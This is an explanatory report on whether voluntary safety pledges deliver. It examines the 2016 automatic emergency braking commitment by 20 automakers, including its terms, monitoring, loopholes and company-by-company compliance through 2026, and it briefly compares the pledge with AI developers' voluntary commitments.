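# Do voluntary industry safety pledges deliver? The compliance record of automakers, and what it shows about AI developers' commitments

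## What a voluntary safety pledge is and how to tell whether it delivered

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by firms to do something that no law requires, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Industries have made such promises about toxic emissions, energy use and car equipment. Since 2023, leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers have made them to governments about the safety of their systems. It is hard to learn from the AI pledges alone whether firms keep such promises and whether anything changes when they do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the 2023 American commitments gave no criteria for deciding when a company had done enough, so they had to write their own before they could score any company.

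Car safety pledges are easier to check because cars can be counted and tested. Every vehicle built for sale in the United States must carry its own 17-character identification number, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. Whether a car has a safety device is a yes-or-no question, and anyone who doubts the maker can buy the car and test it. The deadlines for several car pledges have also passed, so the results can be compared with what was promised. The most complete record is for a 2016 pledge by 20 automakers to fit nearly all new American cars and light trucks with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which detects an imminent collision and brakes without waiting for the driver. On 2 December 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded body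 that tests and rates cars, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that the companies had reached the last milestone.

### Pledges, standards, ratings and private policies

A pledge is one of several methods of getting a safety feature into cars. These methods differ mainly in who sets the requirement and what happens to a firm that doesn't meet it.

A binding standard has the force of law. Under a 1966 act, NHTSA writes federal motor vehicle safety standards, each of which must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. NHTSA (2020) describes them as a minimum threshold of performance. The agency has issued one for automatic emergency braking, but carmakers do not yet have to meet it. It covers speeds of up to 90 mph and requires cars to avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests. In November 2026 the agency proposed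 moving the deadline for major automakers from September 2029 to September 2031 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

Even under binding law, the United States relies on self-certification. The manufacturer, rather than a government inspector, certifies before a vehicle goes on sale that it meets every applicable standard, and the law requires the manufacturer to take "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA's compliance office then runs random tests on new vehicles, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, and the handbook puts the civil penalty at up to $27,168 for each violation. A firm under a pledge may similarly provide an attestation, which is a signed statement that its product meets a stated requirement. A false certification exposes the firm to testing, fines and recalls under the safety act, but the pledge itself carries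 no legal penalty.

Consumer ratings influence carmakers through sales. NHTSA has crash-tested cars since 1978 under its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which gives buyers star ratings and identifies models with recommended safety technologies. The agency also publishes results by model. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, from September 2026, reported that 102 models from 10 automakers had met its new criteria for protecting pedestrians. IIHS runs its own tests and gives its own awards. A carmaker that ignores a rating breaks no law or promise and loses only the customers who care about the score. Testers can make their tests harder without anyone's consent. In 2024, IIHS replaced its original front crash prevention test with one at higher speeds, and it says that manufacturers have responded.

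A firm's private policy constrains it even less. A carmaker can decide to fit a feature in all its models and reverse the decision the next year without anyone outside the company knowing. The policy becomes a pledge, however modest, once the firm announces it and commits to following it.

Pledges vary in how much government is involved. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2002), borrows a classification that separates agreements negotiated between industry and government, public programmes that any firm may join, and promises an industry makes by itself. Negotiated agreements are the closest to regulation, since officials expect firms to comply and often warn them that a law may follow if they don't. The braking pledge is close to a negotiated agreement, because NHTSA and IIHS brokered it.

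In practice these instruments overlap. By early 2016 NHTSA had decided to list emergency braking among the technologies in its ratings programme, IIHS was rewarding it, and the automakers were promising to install it. This overlap helps safety, but it makes the effect of the promise hard to isolate.

### Three questions to ask of a pledge

Three questions separate the things people tend to mean when they say that a pledge worked.

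1. *Did the firms meet it?* Compliance means doing what the pledge's own words require, by its own deadline. A firm that keeps an easy promise has complied, and a firm that just misses a hard one has not.
2. *Could an outsider tell?* A pledge is verifiable if someone outside the firm can check compliance from evidence that the firm does not alone control.
3. *Did it have an additional effect?* The additional effect is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the pledge.

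An industry can keep a pledge that changed very little. In an invented example, a country's carmakers promise to put a warning light for worn brakes on at least 95% of new cars within five years. When they sign, 70% of new cars already have the light, and the share has been rising by five percentage points a year because the part keeps getting cheaper. Five years later, government inspectors find the light on 96% of new cars, so the carmakers have kept their promise. But the share would have reached 95% anyway if the old trend had continued. The promise therefore added about one percentage point, although the industry could truthfully advertise a rise of 26.

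A broken pledge can also make a difference. If the share of cars with the light had been stuck at 70% and the pledge had raised it to 90%, the carmakers would have broken their promise but still fitted the light to many cars that would otherwise have lacked it.

Whether a pledge delivered depends on what it is compared with. Harrison distinguishes three baselines: an earlier year, what would have happened under business as usual, and what a different policy would have produced. In the invented case, the pledge gains 26 points on the first baseline and one point on the second. If the realistic alternative was a law requiring the light on every new car by the same date, the pledge left 4% of cars without it. Harrison observes that supporters of voluntary programmes tend to count any improvement on the present as success, while critics of regulation measure it against perfect compliance and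 efficiency. She also warns about self-selection. Firms that were going to act anyway are the most likely to sign, so a simple before-and-after count tends to overstate the programme's effect.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a pledge. Böhringer and Frondel (2002), in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, proposed that industries promise little more than they already intend to do, and that outsiders, who know less than the firms about costs and plans, can seldom prove it. A monitor can confirm that an industry hit its target without learning whether the target was ambitious. Their evidence was thin, because they tested the idea on German industry's climate declaration and found usable data for only one sector, cement, where they saw no significant departure from business as usual. They were also writing about promises that an industry makes without serious bargaining, and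 they thought negotiated targets were much more likely to go further. Their doubt therefore applies less directly to a pledge that a regulator helped to draft, though it is still the right doubt to start from. Wang and colleagues take a similar view, recommending that AI companies publish what they did to fulfil each commitment so that readers can see whether the companies changed course.

Laws can fail this test too. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst's 2017 history of American car safety regulation, argues that NHTSA's later rules mostly spread technologies that manufacturers were already adopting. When the agency set a standard in 2007 for electronic stability control, which helps drivers control a skidding car, 98% of the systems already in use met it. It would be unfair to require proof of an additional effect from pledges but not from regulation.

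### Why firms make pledges

The simplest motive is money. Some improvements pay for themselves, and a firm loses nothing by promising what it would profit from doing. Harrison also cites pressure from customers, investors and insurers. That pressure is fairly recent in the car industry. Mashaw and Harfst recount that before 1966 manufacturers seldom advertised safety, and people inside and outside the industry believed that it did not sell. That changed with airbags, once newspapers began to report on drivers who had walked away from serious collisions. By 2005 the head of the automakers' trade association was telling Congress that companies competed on safety. A company that competes on safety gets good publicity from a joint announcement with the regulator, and gets it on the day of signing, years before all its cars have the promised equipment.

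Pledges also leave firms room to choose their methods. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, use the same approach in several countries, and pursue aims other than limiting their legal risk. A carmaker whose target is a percentage of production can decide which models to leave until last. Firms can also sign up quickly. NHTSA and IIHS announced the braking commitment with ten automakers in September 2015, and twenty had joined by the following March.

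Companies also make voluntary pledges to head off regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) explains this motive in economic terms. Consumers must spend time and money to campaign for a law, so an industry can restrain itself just enough to make the campaign seem not worth the trouble. The paper's data on toxic chemicals fit this explanation, since firms cut releases more as membership of conservation groups, the paper's measure of the threat of regulation, increased. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, about two thirds of industry respondents named avoiding or postponing regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements.

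The tactic appears to work. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, and found that news of fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The programmes were environmental, so applying the result to cars is an inference, but the carmakers that signed the braking pledge accounted for more than 99% of American light vehicle sales.

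A pledge made to head off a law can still deliver, because a company that fears a law may do a good deal to prevent one and might otherwise have done nothing. Whether the pledge delivers depends on how credible the threat of a law is and whether that threat lasts after the signing. If an industry only has to look busy until legislators lose interest, it can promise very little.

### Why regulators accept them

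NHTSA had its own reasons to like pledges, many of which came from its history. Mashaw and Harfst write that the agency began by issuing rules that forced new technology on manufacturers, suffered damaging defeats when companies challenged those rules in court, and by the mid-1980s had largely turned from rulemaking to recalls. A pledge gives companies no rule to challenge and doesn't require the agency to prepare a cost analysis for the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews proposed regulations. Mark Rosekind, who then led NHTSA, told a Senate hearing in November 2016 that voluntary agreements could come three to four years sooner than rules.

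Böhringer and Frondel argue that politicians also accept pledges because this spares them the unpopularity of imposing costs and lets them blame the industry if it fails to meet the pledges.

In January 2016, three advocacy groups, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen, petitioned NHTSA to make emergency braking compulsory. NHTSA refused and gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2017), the American government's official journal. It said the research, public consultation and lead time behind a rule would delay the technology's arrival as standard equipment by as much as three years, possibly longer. It cited an IIHS estimate that having the equipment three years sooner would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. NHTSA also said that the software was changing fast and that a rule written too early might freeze its development. The agency had other rules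 to write as well, including one on emergency braking for heavy trucks.

Much of this depends on comparing the pledge with a rule that did not exist. The figure of 28,000 crashes came from one of the pledge's two brokers and measures the benefit of getting the equipment early. It does not account for any difference between the equipment carmakers had promised and the equipment a rule might have required. The petitioners had complained about this difference, pointing out that the pledge left out the braking function that adds force when a driver brakes too gently, and that some of its performance requirements were laxer than those in NHTSA's own ratings programme. They also objected that nobody could enforce either a pledge or a rating.

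NHTSA answered that its own ratings, the pledge, and the ratings from IIHS and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports would together bring benefits substantially similar to those of a rule. It did not say how much the pledge would contribute. It also wrote that, given this activity, it had no evidence of a market failure that would justify regulation. The agency promised to monitor the automakers' progress and said it could still begin work on a rule if the pledge proved insufficient.

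## What the 2016 automatic braking pledge required and how it was monitored

NHTSA had said it would monitor the automakers' progress, but what it could monitor depended on what they had put in writing. The pledge consists of 20 letters, one each from Audi, BMW, Fiat Chrysler (now Stellantis), Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati, Mazda, Mercedes-Benz, Mitsubishi, Nissan, Porsche, Subaru, Tesla, Toyota, Volkswagen and Volvo. *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (Beuse, 2016) placed them all on the public record on 25 March 2016, eight days after the announcement.

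The letters share almost all of their text. In most of them, the company "independently and voluntarily" commits to making AEB standard on its own vehicles, so no company made promises on behalf of another. Each company was responsible for every vehicle sold under its brand, including those built by other manufacturers. Some letters were carelessly prepared. Fiat Chrysler wrote that it "plans to conform" and Maserati that it "intends to conform", and both attached a template with the placeholder "(Name of automaker)" still in it. Ford left the same placeholder in the clause that sets its deadlines. The meaning is still clear in each case, but the companies would probably have caught these errors in a document they could be sued over.

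### What the equipment had to do

The companies defined AEB as a combination of two functions. Forward collision warning uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect a vehicle ahead. If its software calculates that a crash is likely, it alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration. Crash imminent braking applies the brakes if the driver has not reacted.

The pledge leaves out dynamic brake support, which the petitioners had wanted and which adds force when a driver brakes too gently. Readers of the fact sheet issued with the announcement could easily have missed this, because NHTSA wrote in it that AEB systems apply the brakes or "increase braking effort" when the driver does too little.

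For the warning, the companies borrowed two tests from NHTSA's ratings programme. Both use time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. The alert must come at least 2.4 seconds before impact when the vehicle ahead is slowing down, and at least 2.0 seconds when it is travelling at a slower speed. For a car closing at 25 mph, a two-second warning comes when the gap is about 73 feet. The companies left out another NHTSA warning test, in which the vehicle ahead is stopped.

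The pledge used a braking test from IIHS, in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 12 mph and at 25 mph, and testers measure how much the system slows the car before impact. A system meets the pledge if it cuts the speed by at least 10 mph in either test or by at least 5 mph in both, which was enough to earn an "advanced" rating in the evaluation IIHS was then using. The letters differ slightly from this public version. They set the faster test at 24 mph, average the results of five runs, and require cuts of more than 10 or 5 mph, rather than at least those amounts.

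This standard was easy to meet. A system could pass on the 12 mph test alone and do nothing in the 25 mph test. It could also pass by slowing the car by 5 mph in each test and still hit the stationary car at 20 mph in the faster one. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, a car slowed from 25 to 20 mph keeps 64% of its energy, and one slowed to 15 mph keeps 36%.

NHTSA and the companies disclosed these limits. NHTSA described the equipment as "low-speed" AEB in its 2019 progress update. The companies wrote in their letters that many systems worked only when a rear-end collision was imminent, that some worked over a narrow range of speeds, and that dirt, bad weather or harsh light could impair the sensors. They also warned that systems might occasionally brake unnecessarily.

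The letters presented the standard as a minimum. Each company could install a better system, install it sooner, and use any technology that passed the tests. The letters also stated that nothing in the pledge prevented NHTSA or IIHS from pursuing other initiatives to improve AEB, so on paper NHTSA did not give up any power to regulate.

### How many vehicles, and by when

IIHS (2016) and NHTSA announced that AEB would be standard on "virtually all" cars and light trucks by 1 September 2022, and on virtually all heavier pickups and vans by 1 September 2025. In their letters, the companies instead wrote "substantially all", which they defined as 95% of the vehicles that a company makes for the American market between 1 September of the target year and 31 August of the next. The first test of compliance was therefore the production year that ended on 31 August 2023. The announcement omitted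 this definition, but several of the letters were dated before it, so nobody loosened the target afterwards.

Companies had to reach 95% over the production year as a whole, which gave them much less than twelve months of extra time. A company that built vehicles at a steady pace and had AEB on none of them on 1 September 2022 would have had to fit it to every vehicle from about 19 September onwards. The count came a year later because the production year had to end first.

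A company could also exempt police and other emergency vehicles from the count, along with any model due for redesign or retirement within 12 months of the deadline, as long as the new version had AEB or nothing replaced the old one. For some companies, the second exemption could cover more vehicles than the 5% allowance, because one popular model near the end of its run may make up a large part of a year's output.

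The remaining deadlines depend on the gearbox and on the gross vehicle weight rating, which is the most a vehicle may weigh when loaded. Companies could leave vehicles with manual transmissions out of the first count and deal with them two years later. Pickups and vans rated between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, known as Class 2b, had three more years. IIHS gives the Ford F-250 Super Duty, the Chevrolet Silverado 2500HD and the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 as examples. Only five of the 20 companies make such vehicles for the American market: Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis. IIHS applied the deadlines like this:

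| Vehicles that had to reach 95% as a group | Production year |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,500 pounds, manual transmissions optional | September 2022 to August 2023 |
| Up to 8,500 pounds, manual transmissions included | September 2024 to August 2025 |
| Up to 10,000 pounds | September 2025 to August 2026 |

In the last two rows, "as a group" means that the heavier vehicles had no separate threshold. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) explained that once these vehicles were included, companies would have to meet the 95% threshold across their entire production.

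A company that builds a million vehicles a year, 40,000 of them in Class 2b, could leave AEB off all 40,000 and still reach 96%, above the combined target of 95%. If the target applied to Class 2b alone, the company would have to equip 38,000 of them. General Motors already met the combined target in 2023 with AEB on only 6% of its heavier vehicles.

The letters can be read more strictly. Companies that postponed their manual vehicles promised AEB on "substantially all such vehicles" by the later date, which most naturally means 95% of the manual vehicles. Honda, which sold nothing in the heavier class, used the same phrase for any such vehicles it might begin to sell. But the definition of "substantially all" refers to 95% of vehicles intended for sale in the United States, without distinguishing by class, which supports the way IIHS counted. The drafting left the point open, and IIHS, one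 of the pledge's two brokers, settled it in the companies' favour.

The pledge also had no interim milestones, as IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) acknowledged. A company could therefore fit no AEB for six years without breaking the pledge.

### Who settled the terms

The negotiation took about six months. On 11 September 2015 NHTSA and IIHS called on automakers to form a working group. Ten companies had committed by then, but only in principle. The U.S. Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, said at that stage that NHTSA and IIHS would set the performance criteria and decide how soon AEB would become standard.

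The companies had a large say in both what the pledge required and how it was monitored. In its covering letter of 4 March 2016, Tesla called the text an "industry-drafted commitment". The same day, Fiat Chrysler credited the "vision and guidance" of NHTSA and IIHS. Both accounts may be right, since a regulator can steer a document that an industry writes. Tesla had little reason to flatter either side because, by its own account to NHTSA, all its vehicles had had AEB since about October 2014, either from the factory or through a software update.

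The working group's meetings brought together the automakers, their two trade associations, IIHS, NHTSA and Canada's transport ministry. NHTSA wrote minutes and put them in the public docket, and it later listed the participants in its Federal Register notice. Safety and consumer groups did not take part in these meetings, but several, including Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, the Consumer Federation of America, Consumer Reports, Consumer Watchdog and Public Citizen, attended a separate one on 29 January 2016. The minutes of the working group's sixth meeting, held three days later, describe it.

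The Center for Auto Safety does not appear on NHTSA's list for that January meeting, although it had joined a petition for a binding rule two weeks earlier. Its director, Clarence Ditlow, attacked the pledge on the day it was announced, calling it "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive" in the Center's *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking Deal a Safety Sellout* (2016). He objected that companies could keep selling AEB in options packages at any price until 2022, and said the tests should have included one at 40 mph. He also accused NHTSA of excluding safety advocates from private talks.

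Ditlow hoped the next transportation secretary would throw out the braking pledge, as Brock Adams had thrown out a voluntary agreement from the 1970s. Adams's predecessor, William Coleman, had made that agreement with the car industry on passive restraints, devices such as airbags that protect people automatically.

Ditlow was right that the people who wanted stricter terms were absent from the meetings where the terms were set, though "secret" is an overstatement, given the minutes and the meeting they got in January. That meeting came less than four weeks before Jaguar Land Rover's letter of 25 February, which left little time to reopen the text. Under ordinary rulemaking, NHTSA would have published a proposal and invited anyone to comment on it. Here, outsiders could read what the working group had discussed but had no formal way to object.

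### Letters, yearly reports and published tables

The companies and the two brokers agreed on a simple procedure for tracking progress:

1. NHTSA posts each company's commitment letter in docket NHTSA-2015-0101, an online public file.
2. From 2017, each company submits a report to the docket by 31 October every year. It gives the proportion of vehicles, out of all those made for the American market in the twelve months to 31 August, that conform to the pledge.
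3. NHTSA and IIHS publish updates on the companies' progress, with help from Consumer Reports.

The progress updates were the most visible part of the monitoring. In their letters, the companies recorded only that NHTSA and IIHS had agreed to publish progress reports "occasionally", but the two organisations promised annual updates in their fact sheet. They reported progress by model year in the first update. By 2019 NHTSA was reporting on the period from 1 September to 31 August, which matches the pledge. IIHS later ranked all 20 companies in a single table, so readers could easily see which were behind. Consumer Reports used the 2020 update to demand that the lagging companies, "especially Fiat Chrysler", explain exactly how they would catch up.

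In its letter, BMW promised to report the share of its vehicles "with an AEB system", while the other companies promised to report the share that conformed to the specifications. BMW's figure could therefore include vehicles whose systems were too weak to pass the IIHS test.

Companies could also stop reporting once they had shown that they met the target, and they expected others to treat their obligations as fulfilled from then on. Consumer Reports' *Two more automakers cross finish line*, a joint release with IIHS, described the reports as annual only "until they meet the target". As a result, IIHS's 2023 table carried over figures for BMW, Stellantis, Tesla and Toyota from earlier reports, and it listed only "95+" for Audi, Mazda, Toyota and Volkswagen. The reports therefore showed the year a company first reached 95%, but the company did not have to prove that it stayed there. If a company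 had later dropped AEB from a model, buyers could have noticed from the specifications, but the table might not have changed.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check the equipment itself fairly well because the test procedures were public, the cars were on sale, and IIHS was already testing models and publishing ratings. An "advanced" rating from IIHS showed, independently of the automaker's claims, that a model's braking met the pledge.

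To comply, manufacturers had to attest that their systems met the warning and braking standards, according to IIHS. They did not need those ratings, and the letters do not require an outside test before a vehicle counts. A missing attestation could lower a company's reported share. Consumer Reports found AEB standard on all of Jaguar Land Rover's 2021 models, yet the 2020 table put the company's share at zero for the production year just ended. IIHS explained in a note that the company had not reported that its systems met the performance requirements.

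The production counts were harder to check. Only a manufacturer knows exactly how many vehicles it built in a given twelve months and how many had AEB, and the letters give nobody the right to inspect its records. IIHS disclosed this by labelling the percentages "as reported by manufacturer".

Consumer Reports provided the closest thing to an independent count by calculating the share of each company's models that had AEB as standard equipment. IIHS published the results beside the companies' own figures in 2020, and the two often differed. Audi reported AEB on 99% of the vehicles it had built, while Consumer Reports found it standard on 83% of Audi's models. For Subaru, the figures were 99% and 57%.

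These gaps are not evidence of false reporting. Subaru did not offer AEB on cars with manual transmissions, which the pledge allowed it to exclude, and three of its models came with a manual transmission unless the buyer paid extra. Consumer Reports also counted models while the companies counted vehicles, so a model with few sales affected the Consumer Reports figure as much as a bestseller did, but barely changed the company's figure. The periods differed too, since Consumer Reports covered the 2021 model year and the companies reported on production up to August 2020. A comparison this rough could have exposed a company that claimed 95% while selling most of its range without AEB, but not one that reported 96% when the true figure was 93%.

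Outside evidence was scarcest for the heavier vehicles. IIHS retired the braking test used in the pledge in 2024, two years before the last deadline. In October 2026, about five weeks after the final production year ended, IIHS (2026) published its first crash avoidance ratings for commercial vehicles, including cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups. Many vehicles scored "marginal" or "poor". The new test uses higher speeds, so a vehicle can fail it and still pass the old one, and the results do not show that any automaker broke the pledge.

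Even the companies' own figures for Class 2b vehicles were incomplete. General Motors reported building these vehicles in the year covered by IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*, but did not report what percentage had AEB. Its letter had promised only an overall figure for all its vehicles, so it did not have to give a separate one for Class 2b.

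## How far each automaker met the braking pledge, 2017 to 2026

All 20 companies kept the braking pledge as IIHS counted it. Mercedes-Benz and Tesla already had automatic braking on more than 95% of their vehicles when the companies filed their first reports in 2017, while five others reached that level only in the last permitted year, which ended on 31 August 2023. The deadline for heavier pickups and vans was August 2026, and all five companies that build them met it, with heavy and light vehicles counted together.

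The table shows what percentage of its light vehicles (up to 8,500 pounds) each company reported building with AEB that met the pledge. Each year is a production year ending on 31 August. The figures for 2017 to 2019 come from NHTSA's December 2019 update. The later figures come from IIHS, which published those for 2020 in December 2020, those for 2021 and 2022 in December 2022, and those for 2023 in December 2023.

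| Company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | First reached 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100* | 100* | 2017 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 2017 |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2019 |
| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ | 2019 |
| BMW | 28 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99* | 99* | 2020 |
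| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2020 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ | 2020 |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+* | 2020 |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 2020 |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ | 2020 |
| Ford | 1 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 2021 |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 | 2021 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 2022 |
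| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 | 2022 |
| Stellantis (Fiat Chrysler until 2021) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96* | 2022 |
| Kia | 11 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 | 2023 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 | 2023 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 | 2023 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 | 2023 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 | 2023 |

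An asterisk marks a figure that IIHS carried over from an earlier report. Where the table has "95+", IIHS gave no exact number.

### Why the first results came in two tables

NHTSA published the 2017 results in two tables. One lists seven companies, including Mercedes-Benz, Toyota and Honda, under "Vehicles with AEB standard", meaning that every buyer of a model got AEB. The other lists the remaining 13 under "Vehicles produced with AEB", which could include vehicles whose buyers paid extra for it. NHTSA reported that four companies had made AEB standard on more than half of their 2017 vehicles, and that another five had built more than 30% of theirs with it "even without making it standard". Honda and Maserati both reported 30%, but Honda's figure covered standard equipment and Maserati's could include optional equipment.

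The wording of the pledge probably caused the split. In the letters that Beuse filed, the companies promised to make AEB standard equipment, but the clause on yearly reports covered only the proportion of vehicles that conformed to the specifications. A car with optional AEB conforms if its buyer ordered the option.

After the first year, NHTSA stopped separating standard from optional AEB. Its second update, *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*, has a single column for the vehicles each of the 20 companies produced with AEB, next to Consumer Reports' count of models that had it as standard. General Motors had built 24% of its vehicles with AEB, yet Consumer Reports found it standard on none of the company's 2019 models. The percentages in the table above therefore include vehicles whose buyers paid extra for AEB. This matters less as a company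 gets close to 95%, because few buyers' options are that popular.

NHTSA also revised three of the 2017 figures in its 2019 update without explaining why. It lowered BMW's from 58% to 28% and Ford's from 2% to 1%, and raised Kia's from 5% to 11%. Kia's first figure covered only standard equipment, so the higher one may include options. BMW's revision is harder to explain, and it changes the company's 2018 result, 49%, from a 9-point fall to a 21-point rise.

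Some cars that could brake by themselves did not count toward the pledge. Every Volvo had a low-speed braking system in 2017, but not all of them had the forward collision warning that the pledge also required, so Volvo's share of qualifying cars was 68%. Mazda also sold cars with automatic braking but no warning. Tesla's share included cars that had received automatic emergency braking through a software update, although the feature was switched off on some of them for part of the year.

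### From two companies to fifteen

About 30% of the 20 companies' new vehicles had AEB in 2017. Toyota built the most vehicles with it, 1.4 million of its 2.5 million. General Motors came second with 551,777, but that was a fifth of its output.

The overall share of vehicles with AEB rose to about half in 2018, when Nissan went from 14% to 78%. Hyundai and Ford made similar gains in 2019, and the participating automakers together built more than 9.5 million vehicles with AEB that year. Audi and Volvo passed 95%, bringing the number of companies that had met the target to four. In IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), Consumer Reports' David Friedman accused General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover of "letting their customers down". Each had reported AEB on fewer than a third of its vehicles.

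Six more companies reached the target in 2020. NHTSA (2020) announced that the ten companies that had now met it were installing AEB in "all new passenger vehicles". This slightly overstated the result, since eight of them had reported between 96% and 99%. The pandemic cut production for the American market by 23% that year, but the number of vehicles built with AEB fell by only 9%. NHTSA took this as evidence that the manufacturers had kept up their efforts, but they may just have been following model plans made before the pandemic.

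Ford and Honda reached the 95% threshold in 2021, bringing the total to 12 automakers, according to Consumer Reports' *Joint IIHS-CR release* of that December. Mitsubishi, Nissan and Stellantis followed in 2022, and IIHS put the total at 15. That total included every company that had ever reached 95%, but only 14 were above the threshold that year because Honda had slipped to 93%, which IIHS attributed to supply chain issues. Honda had not broken its pledge, because the production year that counted had not yet begun. It reported 100% for that year.

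### The late movers

Stellantis made most of its progress just before the deadline. As Fiat Chrysler, it had AEB on 6% of its vehicles in 2017 and 14% in 2020. It reached 43% in 2021 and 96% in 2022. Mitsubishi made a jump of the same size a year earlier, from 39% to 92%.

Four companies needed a large rise in the final year to meet the pledge. General Motors went from 73% to 98%, Porsche from 70% to 96%, Maserati from 71% to 96% and Jaguar Land Rover from 75% to 99%. Kia also met the pledge in 2023 but needed a rise of only one percentage point.

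Shares can move this fast because companies add AEB one model at a time. *GM Now Including Automatic Emergency Braking In Almost All Its Vehicles* (2023), from GM Authority, a news site that follows General Motors, lists the company's changes. In the 2021 model year, AEB was standard on 42% of GM's models and optional on another 36%. For 2022, the company made it standard on seven models where it had been optional, including the Chevrolet Silverado 1500 and GMC Sierra 1500 pickups. The Chevrolet Malibu, Colorado and Corvette and the GMC Canyon followed for 2023. General Motors never offered AEB on the Chevrolet Camaro, a sports car, and still reported 98%. Either Camaros fell within the 5% of vehicles that the pledge allowed to lack AEB, or the company excluded some or all of them under one of the exemptions.

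Jaguar Land Rover reported 0% for four years and then 60%. Consumer Reports had found AEB standard on 62% of its 2019 models and 92% of its 2020 models, so the company was selling cars with AEB while it reported 0%. Because it had not attested that these systems met the pledge's requirements, some of the later rise may reflect a change in what it could attest to rather than new equipment. The published reports do not show whether it had to improve the systems first.

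The share of Maseratis with automatic emergency braking (AEB) fell from 69% to 48% in 2020. Consumer Reports had found that no Maserati model came with AEB as standard that model year, so the share depended on how many customers ordered it.

All of these companies complied, and one that reached 96% in the last year kept its promise as fully as Tesla did. In the meantime, though, buyers were much less likely to find conforming AEB on some companies' vehicles than on others'. In 2019, Toyota built 8% of its light vehicles without it, while General Motors built 71% without it.

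### How solid the 2023 result is

Companies had to be at 95% in the production year that ended in August 2023. IIHS published exact new figures for that year for only 13 of them. It carried over earlier results for four others (BMW, Stellantis, Tesla and Toyota), so the published evidence that they met the pledge that year is their earlier compliance.

Carrying an old figure forward can hide a decline like Honda's. If Honda had stopped reporting after 2021, IIHS would presumably have repeated its 96% in the next table, and readers would not have known that the true figure was 93%. A small decline would not have taken BMW or Tesla below the threshold, because they were four or five percentage points above it, but Stellantis was only one point above.

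The margins were also thin at Maserati and Porsche, which both reported 96%. The companies did their own counting, and a modest error could have changed either result. NHTSA and IIHS each published a table for 2020, and the two agree for every company, but both tables came from the same company filings, so their agreement rules out copying errors without confirming that the counts were right.

IIHS's tables also do not show how many vehicles with manual transmissions the companies left out. In December 2023 IIHS wrote that more than three-quarters of the automakers already met the threshold with manuals included, but it did not name the rest. Its announcement of the final milestone in December 2026 gave no separate results for manuals.

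Because of these gaps, the figures for particular companies may be off by a point or two, but there is much less doubt about the industry as a whole. Consumer Reports keeps its own record of which models have AEB as standard, and its associate director of safety policy, William Wallace, said in IIHS's 2023 announcement that buyers would find AEB on almost any new vehicle.

### How an average hid the heavier vehicles

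Wallace also urged the makers of heavier vehicles to make AEB standard "right away". The percentages that the five makers of Class 2b pickups and vans reported were far less even than those for light vehicles:

| Company | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 62 | about 75 | 76 | 78 | not published |
| General Motors | 0 | not published | not reported | 6 | not published |
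| Mercedes-Benz | 0 | not published | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Nissan | 9 | 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stellantis | 11 | 13 | 34 | 47 | 100 |

In 2023 General Motors had automatic emergency braking on 6% of its Class 2b vehicles and Stellantis had it on 47%. Yet of the two, only General Motors had already met the target for 2026.

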